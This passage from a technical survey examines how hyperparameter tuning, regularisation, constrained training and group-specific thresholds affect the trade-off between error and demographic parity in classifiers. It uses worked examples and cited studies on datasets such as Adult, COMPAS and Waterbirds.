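This study uses balanced accuracy instead of error, and the ratio of selection rates instead of the parity gap. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on recorded positives and recorded negatives, so a classifier that rejects everybody scores 0.5 even if 75% of the labels are negative. Selection rates of 0.02 and 0.04 have a ratio of 0.5 but a gap of only 0.02, while rates of 0.50 and 0.60 have a ratio of 0.83 and a gap of 0.10. Optimising the ratio can therefore lead to a model with a larger gap.

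### Varying only the settings that matter

If some hyperparameters mainly affect error and others mainly affect the gap, a search wastes effort by always varying all of them. Theodorakopoulos, Wever and Lindauer (2026) changed ParEGO to take advantage of such differences in *Dynamic Hyperparameter Importance for Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization*.

1. For the first third of the budget, the program varies every hyperparameter, as ParEGO normally does.
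2. It draws a new pair of weights for the two measures every ten trials.
3. From the results so far, it estimates how much tuning each hyperparameter would improve the current weighted score. It averages this contribution over the different combinations of hyperparameters that could change along with it.
4. It varies only the smallest set of hyperparameters that accounts for 80% of the predicted improvement. The others keep their values from the best setting found so far for those weights.
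5. In about one trial in ten, it draws a random setting from the full range, in case its estimates are wrong.

On tuning tasks, this improved the quality of the final front by 62% over standard ParEGO. Holding the unimportant hyperparameters at their best values so far mattered most of the design choices, and random or default values worked much worse. The calculation added about nine seconds per trial, which is little if a model takes several minutes to train.

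Theodorakopoulos and colleagues had picked tasks on which the important hyperparameters change with the weights, but the method also beat ParEGO on 20 randomly selected tasks. The objectives in all of these tasks were accuracy and either training time or memory use. Nobody has tested whether the method helps as much with the parity gap, though Perrone and colleagues' finding about regularisation makes it plausible that different hyperparameters matter at the two ends of the front.

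### Tuning for accuracy alone

A search would not need to include parity if tuning for accuracy also closed the gap. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, using neural networks trained with differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. The training algorithm caps each person's influence on every step and adds random noise. Both changes can affect groups unequally, and earlier research had suggested that retuning the hyperparameters for private training might correct this.

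Demelius and colleagues trained networks on six datasets. They chose settings by cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the validation set, and measured the results on a separate test set. For most of the tabular datasets they tried all 384 combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data, activation function, optimiser and cap on individual influence.

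They could measure the parity gap on five of the six datasets. When they reused the best settings from ordinary training, private training significantly widened the gap on Adult and on a census employment dataset. Retuning for accuracy reduced the error on all six datasets but narrowed the parity gap only on Adult, where it removed the effect of private training altogether. On the employment data, it did not improve any fairness measure. When they tuned instead for the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores rank positives above negatives, the gap narrowed only on COMPAS.

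Demelius and colleagues doubt that also tuning for fairness would help much more, because private models with similar accuracy had similar differences in accuracy between groups. That evidence does not settle the question for demographic parity, since two groups can have equal accuracy and very different selection rates. Their search also fixed the network size and included no penalty on large weights, so it left out some of the settings most likely to change the gap.

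## How capacity and other settings move error and parity

A search measures the error and parity gap for each combination of settings, but doesn't explain why they change. Two mechanisms account for much of the change. More capacity lets a model use more of the differences between people, including differences that correlate with group membership. Regularisation pulls scores towards the average, which changes how many people in each group score above the threshold.

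### What extra capacity lets a model use

In a hypothetical population of 500 men and 500 women, 200 of each sex have a degree. Among those with a degree, 150 of the men and 50 of the women work long hours. The chance of a high income is 0.8 for people with a degree who work long hours, 0.3 for people with a degree who don't, and 0.1 for people without a degree. These chances are the same for men and women, and sex is not an input to the model. With a threshold of 1/2, decision trees of different sizes would give the following results on new cases.

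| Tree | Whom it selects | Error | Men / women selected | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | nobody | 0.280 | 0% / 0% | 0 |
| Asks about the degree | everybody with a degree | 0.240 | 40% / 40% | 0 |
| Also asks about hours | people with a degree and long hours | 0.160 | 30% / 10% | 0.20 |
| Grown until each end point holds one training case | partly random | 0.256 | 33% / 23% | 0.10 |

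The question about degrees lowers the error without creating a parity gap, because degrees are equally common in both groups. The question about hours lowers the error much further, but among people with degrees, long hours are three times as common for men as for women, so the model selects men at three times the rate of women. The tree with both questions is the best classifier for these features, and its parity gap is 0.20, twice the base-rate gap.

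The largest tree keeps splitting on irrelevant details until it memorises its training data. It then gives each new person the recorded label of one similar person, so somebody with a 0.3 chance of a high income gets a positive label three times in ten. Each group's selection rate therefore equals its base rate. Overfitting halves the parity gap, but only by making many decisions at random.

Extra capacity that captures real patterns generally moves a model towards the best unconstrained classifier. This usually widens the parity gap, because very simple models tend to give nearly everyone the same label. But extra capacity can also narrow the gap. In the uniform population discussed earlier, a model that scored people only by their group's base rate had a gap of 1, while a more flexible model had a gap of 0.25.

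### Shrinking scores is like raising the threshold

Suppose regularisation shrinks every score $s$ towards the average score $m$, leaving a fraction $k$ of the distance:

$$s' = m + k(s - m).$$

The new score exceeds 1/2 only if the original one satisfied

$$s > m + \frac{1/2 - m}{k}.$$

On Adult the average is about 0.24. If the scores shrink halfway toward this average ($k = 0.5$), a threshold of 1/2 acts like a threshold of 0.24 + 0.26/0.5 = 0.76 on the original scores. A person who scored 0.70 now scores 0.47 and loses the positive label. When $k$ falls below about 0.34, even an original score of 1 ends up below the threshold, so the model selects nobody. Its parity gap is then zero and its error equals the base rate of 0.24.

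As an example of what happens before that point, suppose two thirds of the people are men, the base rates are 0.31 for men and 0.11 for women, and the original scores are the true probabilities. Nine percent of the men and 1% of the women have scores above 0.76, and these scores average 0.88. Another 21% of the men and 9% of the women have scores spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.76.

| | Original scores | All scores shrunk by half | Only the men's threshold raised, to 0.65 |
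|---|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 30% | 9% | 18% |
| Women selected | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Parity gap | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Women's rate divided by men's | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Difference in true positive rates | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Error | 0.151 | 0.195 | 0.163 |

Shrinking the model cuts the parity gap by more than half, but it also lowers women's selection rate from a third of the men's to a ninth. Which measure matters depends on the rule the classifier has to meet. Perrone and colleagues give the "80% rule" as an example of a legal limit that a search could enforce. That rule applies to the ratio of the selection rates, whereas a limit on their difference would favour the shrunk model here.

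Shrinking also adds 4.4 percentage points of error, while raising only the men's threshold reaches the same gap by adding 1.2. A model on the limit curve has one group's threshold above 1/2 and the other's below it, whereas shrinking raises both thresholds.

The effect of shrinking depends on the average. When the average is about 0.45, as in COMPAS, shrinking by half moves the effective threshold only to 0.55, and the model keeps selecting some people until $k$ falls below 0.09. When it is 0.70, as in German Credit, the same shrinkage lowers the threshold to 0.30, and the model selects everybody once $k$ falls below 0.29. If the average were 1/2, shrinking would not change any decisions.

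Real penalties do not shrink every score by the same proportion. In logistic regression, a penalty acts on the log-odds. Halving the distance from the average on that scale also gives an effective threshold of 0.76, but at $k$ = 0.34 the threshold is about 0.90, and it never reaches 1. Penalties can also suppress some features more than others. If they remove individual detail but keep group membership, scores move towards each group's own average and the gap can widen.

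### Measuring how much each setting matters

When a search varies seven or ten settings at once, it is hard to see which ones changed the parity gap. Functional analysis of variance, or fANOVA, estimates how much of the variation in a result each setting accounts for. It fits a model, usually a random forest, that predicts the result from the settings. For each setting, it averages the predictions over all values of the other settings and measures how much that average varies as the setting changes.

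Suppose a search over random forests gives these parity gaps.

| | Few trees | Many trees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Deep | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Depth accounts for 91% of the variation in the four gaps. The variance of the gaps is 0.0054, and the variance of the average gaps at the two depths, 0.03 and 0.17, is 0.0049. The number of trees accounts for 7%. The remaining 2% is an interaction, because adding trees widens the gap more when the trees are deep.

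These percentages depend on the range of the search. If the search had covered only deep trees, the number of trees would account for all of the variation. The percentages also don't show whether raising a setting widens or narrows the gap. fANOVA gives useless models the same weight as good ones, so a setting can seem important merely because its extreme values stop the model from learning.

Perrone and colleagues applied fANOVA to the parity gap, with 1,000 random settings for each combination of model type and dataset.

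| Model | Setting with the largest effect on the parity gap |
|---|---|
| Random forest | maximum tree depth |
| Boosted trees | L1 penalty on weights, or number of trees |
| Neural network | initial learning rate |
| Linear model | strength of the penalty on weights |

An L1 penalty grows with the absolute size of each weight and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. The learning rate belongs on the list because every network trained for the same number of passes through the data, so a network trained with small steps stops before it has moved far from its starting point, which has much the same effect as a penalty. The paper calls this setting "eps", the usual name for a tiny constant in the same training algorithm, so it may not have been the learning rate. The results for equal opportunity were similar.

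They then sampled 100 random configurations per model type on the Adult dataset, once with all settings free to vary and once with the most important setting fixed at its default. Fixing it left fewer models within the parity limit. For random forests, that setting is maximum depth, which is unlimited by default, so fixing it excluded shallow forests.

### Does regularisation make a model less able to tell groups apart?

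Perrone and colleagues conjecture that regularisation narrows the gap because it leaves a model less able to distinguish the groups. They illustrate this with a linear model that selects people whose score $w \cdot x$ is at least zero, where $x$ holds a person's features and $w$ the weights. If group membership is unrelated to the other features and has weight $w_s$, the parity gap is at most

$$P(-w_s \le w \cdot x < 0 \mid \text{group 0}).$$

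If people in group 0 belonged to the other group, their scores would be $w_s$ higher, so the decision would change only for those who fall short of the threshold by no more than $w_s$. If the scores in group 0 are spread evenly from −2 to 2, that is 10% of the group when $w_s$ is 0.4 and 2.5% when it is 0.1.

But a penalty also shrinks the other weights. If every weight halves, the scores run from −1 to 1 and $w_s$ is 0.2, which still affects 10% of the group. No decision changes, because halving a score does not change its sign. The gap narrows in this model only if the penalty shrinks $w_s$ by a larger proportion than the other weights.

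Most linear models also have a constant term, which reflects the average label and which the penalty normally doesn't shrink. When positives are rare, the constant is negative. Shrinking the weights then leaves fewer people whose weighted features add up to enough to offset it, which is the raised threshold described above. The gap can therefore narrow even if the model distinguishes the groups as well as before.

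They also point out that an infinitely strong penalty satisfies every fairness definition, because it sets all the weights to zero. But such a model gives everybody the same label, and on Adult about a quarter of those labels are wrong.

The fANOVA results do not separate useful regularisation from this collapse. In one run on Adult, random search found no forest within the parity limit that beat predicting a low income for everybody. Some of the variation that fANOVA attributes to depth may therefore be the difference between forests that tell people apart and forests that give everybody the same label. A model can still meet a parity limit without collapsing, though. FairBO's best linear model on Adult with a gap of at most 0.1 had an error of 0.175, well below the roughly 0.24 from giving everybody the same label.

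### Different settings at different trade-offs

fANOVA on the parity gap alone leaves open which settings matter to somebody who cares about both measures. Theodorakopoulos, Stahl and Lindauer (2024), in *Hyperparameter Importance Analysis for Multi-Objective AutoML*, trained 1,000 neural networks with random settings on Adult, using race as the group. They rescaled error and parity gap to a common range, took a pair of weights from each model on the Pareto front, and ran fANOVA on the weighted sum for each pair.

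The learning rate and the number of neurons mattered at every balance of error and parity. The learning rate's influence matches the finding for neural networks in the table above, and the number of neurons is a direct measure of capacity. Beta_1, which controls how much weight the training algorithm gives to its past steps, was also influential, but the researchers could not explain why. One possible reason is the search range, which ran from 0.1 to 1.0. Near the upper end, a network responds very slowly to new information, which can leave it poorly trained, and fANOVA counts poorly trained networks like any others.

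A second method, ablation paths, starts from the default settings and changes one setting at a time to its value in the best model, always choosing the change that helps most. It credits each setting with the improvement it brought. By this method, the learning rate helped only at some intermediate trade-offs. The two methods also gave different results for beta_1, which was more important for error under fANOVA and for parity under ablation paths. Ablation paths depend heavily on the defaults, because a setting whose default is already good gets no credit.

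Another problem is that the paper's parity formula divides each group's count of positive predictions by the size of the whole sample, when it should divide by the size of that group. Suppose 850 of 1,000 people are white, roughly the proportion in Adult, and the classifier selects 20% of white people and 20% of everybody else. The parity gap is zero, but the formula gives 170/1,000 − 30/1,000 = 0.14. The formula would give zero if the classifier selected only 3.5% of white people and still selected 20% of everybody else, or if it selected nobody.

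The text beside the formula describes proportions within each group, so the mistake may be only in the printed version. But if the published code computes the formula as printed, the settings that seem to matter for parity may mainly be those that change how many people a network selects overall. Checking the code would show which formula it uses. The later search method by Theodorakopoulos and colleagues is unaffected, because their tests of it did not involve parity.

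### Random forests in which regularisation increased bias

Regularisation can increase bias. Tizpaz-Niari, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found this for two restrictions on random forests in *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries*. They searched the settings of five learning algorithms on six tasks, drawn from Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a bank marketing dataset. They kept only models whose accuracy was at most one percentage point below that of the default settings.

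1. They grouped the models into two or three clusters by accuracy and bias.
2. They trained a small decision tree, at most three questions deep, to predict a model's cluster from its hyperparameters.
3. They repeated this for every task, with three search methods and ten runs of each, and counted how often each setting appeared in the resulting 180 trees.

For random forests, the number of features a tree may consider at each split appeared in 170 of the 180 trees, and the minimum share of training data that each leaf, or end point, must hold appeared in 160. Allowing only a random subset of features at each split and requiring large leaves were each associated with more bias.

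Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues attribute the effect of leaf size to the makeup of the data. A leaf predicts the more common label among its members, and disadvantaged groups have fewer members. On Adult, a minimum leaf size of 5% means that each leaf needs about 1,800 people. Suppose 70% of a group of 500 women have high incomes. The group is too small for its own leaf, so the tree may combine it with 1,400 people, of whom only 20% have high incomes. About a third of the people in the combined leaf have high incomes, so the tree labels everyone in it negative.

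They give no such explanation for the effect of the number of features. One possible explanation is that trees with few features to choose from often have to split on weak ones. Averaging many such trees pulls the forest's scores towards the overall average, and on Adult that raises the effective threshold.

They measured bias as the difference in true positive rates and as the average of the differences in true and false positive rates, not as the parity gap. They must have used the standard rates, although the formulas printed in the paper divide by the size of the whole group, which would make the two rates add up to the selection rate. For decision trees on Adult, they report a difference in true positive rates of up to 50 points between men and women, but the printed formula could give at most 31, because only 31% of men have a positive label.

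Their finding and the claim that regularisation narrows the parity gap can therefore both be true. In the example of the shrunk scores, the parity gap fell from 0.20 to 0.08 while the difference in true positive rates doubled. The two groups of researchers also looked at different models, since Perrone and colleagues included every random setting, even useless ones. Nobody has yet run fANOVA on the parity gap among reasonably accurate models only, which would show whether depth still matters once the trivial forests are excluded.

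The other algorithms gave less consistent results. For support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin, no setting appeared in more than 53 of the 180 trees. For logistic regression, the most frequent setting was the solver, the procedure that finds the weights, which appeared in 175. This is odd because logistic regression has a single best solution for a given penalty, and every solver should reach it. Some solvers probably stopped early, which again acts as regularisation. The COMPAS results deserve little weight because most models there were about 97% accurate, compared with less than 70% in the tuning studies, so one of the 28 features probably reveals the label.

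### Large image networks

All these studies used small models on tabular data. Das and Dooley (2023) extended the search to larger neural networks for such data, including a transformer, and varied their architecture and training settings. Both accuracy and fairness depended on these choices.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for networks with millions of weights. Tan, Hu and Zhang trained image classifiers on seven datasets, with no fairness method, and changed one training choice at a time. Their standard model was ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, with an L2 penalty, which grows with the square of each weight. The table gives results for two of the datasets, averaged over several runs. In Waterbirds, the task is to recognise the type of bird, and the groups are pictures with a water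 or a land background. In Fitzpatrick17k, the task is to recognise malignant skin conditions, and the groups are lighter and darker skin. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, and the parity gap is in percentage points.

| Model | Waterbirds: accuracy / gap | Fitzpatrick17k: AUC / gap |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, L2 penalty | 85.6 / 22.3 | 89.7 / 5.5 |
| ResNet-18, no penalty | 85.4 / 23.5 | 89.7 / 5.6 |
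| ResNet-18, L1 penalty | 77.5 / 8.3 | 82.3 / 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, L2 penalty | 90.1 / 15.2 | 89.9 / 5.2 |
| ResNet-18, AdamW optimiser | 87.1 / 18.5 | 91.4 / 7.7 |

On Waterbirds, the deeper network has both less error and a smaller parity gap because of how the backgrounds are distributed. Most training pictures show water birds on water and land birds on land, but in the test pictures each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. A perfect classifier would therefore have no parity gap on the test set, and the gap moves towards zero as a network gets better at recognising birds, so the result need not contradict the idea that capacity widens gaps. In the other six datasets, depth had no consistent effect on the gap, possibly because all four network sizes had enough capacity, since even ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights.

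The L1 penalty behaved as the calculation with shrunk scores would suggest. It cut the parity gap by more than half on Waterbirds and Fitzpatrick17k and changed little on the other five datasets. On Waterbirds, however, accuracy was 77.5%, slightly below the 77.8% from giving every picture the more common label. On Fitzpatrick17k, the difference between the groups' AUCs widened from 2.9 to 4.7 points. The L2 penalty had little effect on any dataset. Compared with no penalty, it moved the parity gap by less than half a point on five datasets, widened it by 1.6 points on one and narrowed it by 1.1 on another.

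Tan and colleagues recommend focusing tuning on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and on its learning rate. They compared how much the results varied across four optimisers, six batch sizes (the number of examples the network processes before each adjustment) and four network depths. The optimiser caused the most variation in 23 of 35 comparisons, which covered five measures on each of seven datasets.

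Their figures support this advice less well for the parity gap alone. The optimiser caused the most variation on only three of the seven datasets, and batch size caused the most on the other four. Many of the differences are also no larger than the variation between repeated runs with the same settings. On a skin-lesion dataset with age as the group, the gap was 12.3 points with Adam and 19.8 with AdamW, a closely related optimiser, but the standard deviation between AdamW runs was 7.6. Adam also had a lower AUC, 86.5 compared with 88.2 for AdamW.

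Starting from weights learned on a large general collection of images improved accuracy, most of all on the small datasets. It did not consistently narrow the gaps between groups. Tan and colleagues still recommend it because it did not reduce accuracy for the disadvantaged groups.

They also tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, without training them on the tasks. In three of the four model families, the average parity gap shrank with every step up in size. LLaVA's fell from 13.0 points with 7 billion weights to 8.1 with 34 billion, while its average accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.8%. More than half of the reduction in LLaVA's gap comes from one task, recognising wavy hair in photographs of celebrities. On that task the gap between men and women fell from 22.4 to 8.1 points, but accuracy also fell, from 50.2% to 44.8%. That is worse than a coin toss, so the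 smaller gap is not evidence that the larger model recognises wavy hair better.

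## Tuning compared with changing the objective or the criterion

Tuning an ordinary model changes its parity gap only as a side effect, because the training algorithm still minimises error alone. A developer can address fairness directly by adding parity to what the algorithm minimises, setting a separate threshold for each group after training, or judging the classifier by a different fairness measure.

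### Parity inside the training objective

A training algorithm moves a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the quantity it minimises. The parity gap gives no such direction, because a selection rate changes only when somebody's score crosses the threshold, so most small steps leave the gap unchanged. Methods that build parity into training therefore replace the gap with a smooth substitute, which they either add to the objective as a penalty or keep below a limit.

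A poor substitute for the gap in selection rates can be zero while the real gap is large. The simplest substitute is the difference between the groups' average scores. Suppose a model selects everyone who scores above zero. In one group of four, one person scores 6 and three score −1, and in another group all four score 0.75. Both groups average 0.75, so the substitute is zero, but the model selects 25% of the first group and 100% of the second. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) instead averages $\tanh(c \cdot \max(0, s))$, where $s$ is the score. This function is zero for everyone below the threshold and rises quickly toward 1 above it. With the paper's value of $c = 3$, the two groups average 0.25 and 0.98, close to the real selection rates.

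Every penalty of this kind also rewards a model that gives everybody the same label. Padh and colleagues guard against this by adding a tenth of the ordinary training loss to the parity objective. On Adult and COMPAS, competing methods with smaller parity gaps than their method often had errors close to that of such a model.

### Constrained training against tuning

Perrone and colleagues compared the best linear model FairBO found with five specialised methods, all at a parity gap of at most 0.1. Each method received 100 tuning trials, and the figures are validation errors.

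| Method | How it works | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERM | constrains the training of a linear model | 0.164 | 0.185 | 0.285 |
| FairBO | tunes the hyperparameters of a linear model | 0.175 | 0.196 | 0.307 |
| SMOTE | drops the group from the data and rebalances the examples | 0.178 | 0.206 | 0.321 |
| Zafar | limits the link between group and score | 0.187 | 0.272 | 0.411 |
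| FERM preprocessing | transforms the data, then trains a linear model | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.343 |
| Adversary | penalises a model whose output reveals the group | 0.237 | 0.227 | 0.327 |

FERM, short for fair empirical risk minimisation, had the lowest error on all three datasets. Its error was lower than tuning's by 1.1 percentage points on Adult and German Credit, where the reported margins of uncertainty overlap, and by 2.2 points on COMPAS, where they do not. On German Credit, 1.1 points is about three people out of 300. A weak implementation of FERM is unlikely, since Michele Donini worked on both FERM and FairBO. But the paper describes FERM as a method for equal opportunity and does not say which constraint it used here, so a version built for parity might do better.

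The other specialised methods mostly did worse than tuning. The adversarial method's error on Adult was 0.237, the same as the error from predicting a low income for everybody in the same experiments, so the method had probably collapsed to that trivial model. The specialised linear methods also tended to produce smaller gaps than the limit required, which may have reduced their accuracy.

Tuned boosted trees had an error of about 0.16 on Adult, slightly below FERM's 0.164. This does not show that tuning works better than a constraint, because boosted trees can fit patterns that a linear model cannot. Among linear models, which make the fairer comparison, the constraint did better. On COMPAS, where linear models do about as well as boosted trees, tuned boosted trees had an error of 0.310 to 0.313, and FERM still did better. A clean test on Adult would compare tuned boosted trees with boosted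 trees trained under a parity constraint, but neither Perrone and colleagues nor Schmucker and colleagues ran one.

For image classifiers, penalties on the parity gap have a clearer advantage. Tan and colleagues tuned an ordinary network and 13 alternatives separately on each of seven datasets. Two of the alternatives, GapReg and MCDP, penalise differences between groups during training. The results below are for recognising wavy hair in celebrity photographs, with men and women as the groups.

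| Training | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.6% | 32.8 |
| GapReg | 85.6% | 24.1 |
| MCDP | 80.3% | 6.9 |

MCDP had a smaller gap than the ordinary network on all seven datasets, and GapReg did on six. GapReg lost some accuracy or AUC on six datasets, and MCDP did on four. Tan and colleagues conclude from several measures together that a well-tuned ordinary network often rivals specialised methods. The conclusion is weaker for the parity gap alone. The study selected each method's final model by its accuracy in the two groups, so the penalties might have narrowed the gap further under a different selection rule.

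They recommend RandAugment, which randomly distorts training images, because it raised accuracy or AUC on every dataset. However, it did little for parity, reducing the gap by at most 3.3 points.

### Tuning a constrained method

Constrained methods have hyperparameters of their own, so a developer can combine them with tuning. Perrone and colleagues tuned the Zafar and adversarial methods, which were sensitive to their settings, and found models with lower error within the parity limit. FairBO usually needed fewer trials than random search. FERM was not sensitive to its settings, so tuning it helped less.

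Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, found that tuning changed the trade-off between accuracy and fairness only slightly. They tried 25 combinations of settings for the reductions method and 25 for a variant that searches a grid of penalty weights. But they varied only the settings of the fairness procedure, such as its maximum number of iterations, and kept the permitted gap fixed. The underlying boosted trees used their default settings, including depth, so the experiment did not test the hyperparameters that matter most in ordinary tuning. The published results cover only COMPAS, and the models were trained mainly on synthetic records generated with differential privacy.

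### Group thresholds on an accurate model

The third approach does not change training. A developer trains the most accurate model available and then sets a threshold for each group, which takes seconds and works with any model that produces scores. Many researchers have assumed that this method is inferior because it is simple. Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that earlier comparisons were biased against it in two ways.

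First, researchers often used thresholds to equalise the groups exactly while allowing rival methods some disparity. Second, the methods started from different models, so a better result could come from better scores. Padh and colleagues, for example, trained a neural network but took their competitors' results from an earlier paper that used other kinds of model.

Cruz and Hardt use "unprocessing" to compare a constrained model's scores with those of an ordinary model. They keep the constrained model's scores but replace its thresholds with the ones that give the highest accuracy, regardless of fairness. Suppose a constrained model is 80% accurate and unprocessing raises that to 82%. If an ordinary model is 83% accurate, the ordinary model has the better scores, and applying group thresholds to them should give higher accuracy than the constrained model at the same level of fairness.

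Their experiment used a medical survey and five prediction tasks from the newer census data that Ding and colleagues prepared, with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows per task.

1. They combined four types of model with five fairness methods, or with none, which gave 20 combinations.
2. They trained each combination with 50 random hyperparameter settings, or 1,000 models per task.
3. They unprocessed every model and picked the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, whatever its fairness.
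4. They set group thresholds on that model's scores for every permitted level of unfairness and compared the results with all 1,000 models on test data.

On every task, applying thresholds to the single most accurate model matched or beat all the other models, within 95% confidence intervals. The 1,000 models included 200 ordinary ones that differed only in model type and hyperparameters, so tuning by random search also found no better combination of accuracy and fairness than the thresholds gave. The most accurate model always used boosted trees. On three of the five census tasks it also used a fairness method, so these methods sometimes produce better scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may be one reason, since the reductions method took about ten times as long to train.

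Everything above concerns equalized odds. For demographic parity, the theory supports the same conclusion, because group thresholds on the true probabilities trace the limit curve, but the experiments are less consistent. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* compares thresholds on an ordinary classifier with two methods that include parity in training, EPO and FairBiNN. The table gives the hypervolume on test data, averaged over five runs, where larger is better.

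| | Group thresholds | EPO | FairBiNN | Thresholds after adapted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.801 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.816 |
| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.858 |
| CelebA (photographs) | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.820 |

Tuning thresholds gave better results than both EPO and FairBiNN on Adult and worse results than both on COMPAS and UTKFace, though the differences on COMPAS are about as large as the variation between runs. Tuning thresholds was more dependable. It did better than both methods on all four datasets on a second measure, which increases with the number and severity of poor results. Each constrained method produced some good models and some bad ones as its penalty changed.

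In the last column, training also pushes the scores of people near the decision boundary towards the thresholds that exact parity requires. On every dataset, group thresholds gave a larger hypervolume after this training than after ordinary training. Processing the features cannot lower the limit curve, so the scores from ordinary training were probably some way from the true probabilities. Taufiq and colleagues' results for neural networks on Adult are also evidence against thresholds, because adjusting a finished model's scores was suboptimal far more often than penalizing smoothed selection rates.

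The type of model may explain the difference from Cruz and Hardt's results. They trained boosted trees on hundreds of thousands of rows or more, and suggest that such models' scores are close to the best possible. If the scores are poor, decisions made by thresholding them will be poor too. Tuning then matters mainly for getting accurate scores, and the thresholds enforce parity.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi offer some support for using thresholds and similar adjustments to reduce the parity gap. Adjusting predictions after training gave a better score than constrained training in 79.2% of 11,088 paired comparisons. This evidence is limited because the training data were synthetic and the score weights utility and unfairness equally. A model with 84% accuracy and a parity gap of 0.18 gets the same score, 0.170, as a model that gives everybody the same label with 76% accuracy. The comparisons also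 mix parity with equal opportunity, and accuracy with another measure of performance.

### Using the group at decision time

All these steps need group membership for some of the data, at least to measure the gap, but only some of the steps need it for each new person once the system is finished.

| Step | Group at decision time | To change the permitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning ordinary models | not needed | choose another trained model or search again |
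| Constraint or penalty in training | not needed | usually retrain |
| Separate group thresholds | needed | move the thresholds |

Group thresholds cannot work if a company does not know its applicants' sex or race. Perrone and colleagues note that they are also open to legal challenge, because people with the same score can get different decisions. A developer who cannot use thresholds has to accept a higher limit curve and a model that may rely on proxies such as hair length. The main alternatives are then tuning and constrained training, and tuning is easier to add to an existing system because it leaves the training code unchanged.

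### Replacing demographic parity

A developer can also keep the model and change the fairness measure. Under equal opportunity, selection rates stay unequal, but unequal base rates no longer force errors, because a perfect classifier has the same true positive rate in both groups.

Equal opportunity can still add errors to an imperfect model. In the uniform population from the section on the limit curve, group 0 has a base rate of 0.4 and group 1 a base rate of 0.6. The best classifiers under each criterion are as follows.

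| Criterion | Thresholds (group 0 / group 1) | True positive rates | Parity gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.61 / 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.2875 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.43 / 0.56 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.2931 |
| Demographic parity | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0 | 0.3000 |

Equal opportunity adds 0.0056 to the error, less than half of what parity adds, and here it also reduces the parity gap by two thirds. The two criteria differ more as the features predict the labels better. If the features determined every label, equal opportunity would add no error and leave a parity gap of 0.20, while exact parity would add 0.10 to the error.

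The best rule still depends on group membership when the criterion changes. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the best rule under parity, equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates always uses group-specific thresholds. In the example, a person with a probability of 0.5 gets a positive label in group 0 and a negative label in group 1 under either criterion.

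The case for equal opportunity is strongest when the labels are reliable and the groups really differ. If older patients have malignant skin lesions more often, parity in diagnosis means missing cancers in older people or raising false alarms in younger ones. Tan and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom", in which a method reaches parity by making predictions worse for everyone. Parity also doesn't constrain which members of each group are selected. A bank could choose creditworthy applicants in one group and pick applicants at random in the other and still satisfy parity, but it would violate equal opportunity.

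But equal opportunity is only as reliable as the recorded labels. In the earlier example, each group of 100 contains 60 true positives, but the records wrongly list 40 of the second group's as negative. Suppose that all 40 come from one district. A model given the district can match the records exactly by selecting 60 people in the first group and 20 in the second. It then satisfies equal opportunity on the records, with a true positive rate of 100% in both groups. The parity gap of 0.40 shows a difference between the groups, but requiring parity would not correct the decisions. Measured against these records, adding 40 people in the second group produces as many errors as dropping 40 from the first, and nothing indicates which 40 to add.

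Parity is therefore the better aim when there is good reason to think that the groups are equally qualified and that the records understate one group's qualifications. It also suits rules that refer to selection rates and decisions meant to distribute an opportunity evenly, such as invitations to an information day. Anyone can also compute it from the decisions alone. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it cannot measure its true positive rate among all applicants, but it can always compare approval rates.

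Some researchers, cited by Cruz and Hardt, object to equalising error rates at all and think unequal rates should prompt an investigation instead. In the first row of the table, for example, a single threshold treats everyone with the same probability alike, but the true positive rates still differ because the groups' probabilities differ. Equalising those rates would not change the circumstances behind the difference.

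One intermediate choice is conditional demographic parity, which compares selection rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as having the same qualification. Another is to limit several measures at once, as in FairBO's experiment with three limits of 0.05, though different base rates restrict what is possible. When Padh and colleagues trained one network for both parity and equal opportunity on COMPAS, it did well on equal opportunity but not on parity, which they attribute to the difference in base rates.

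## How much parity varies among models with nearly equal error

Without a fairness penalty or group thresholds, tuning can only choose among the models that ordinary training produces. It can narrow the parity gap with little added error only if some of the models with close to the lowest error have much smaller gaps than others. Researchers call the models whose error lies within a chosen tolerance of the best one the Rashomon set. If all of these models have the same gap between the rates at which they select men and women, choosing among them can't narrow it.

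### Every model within a tolerance

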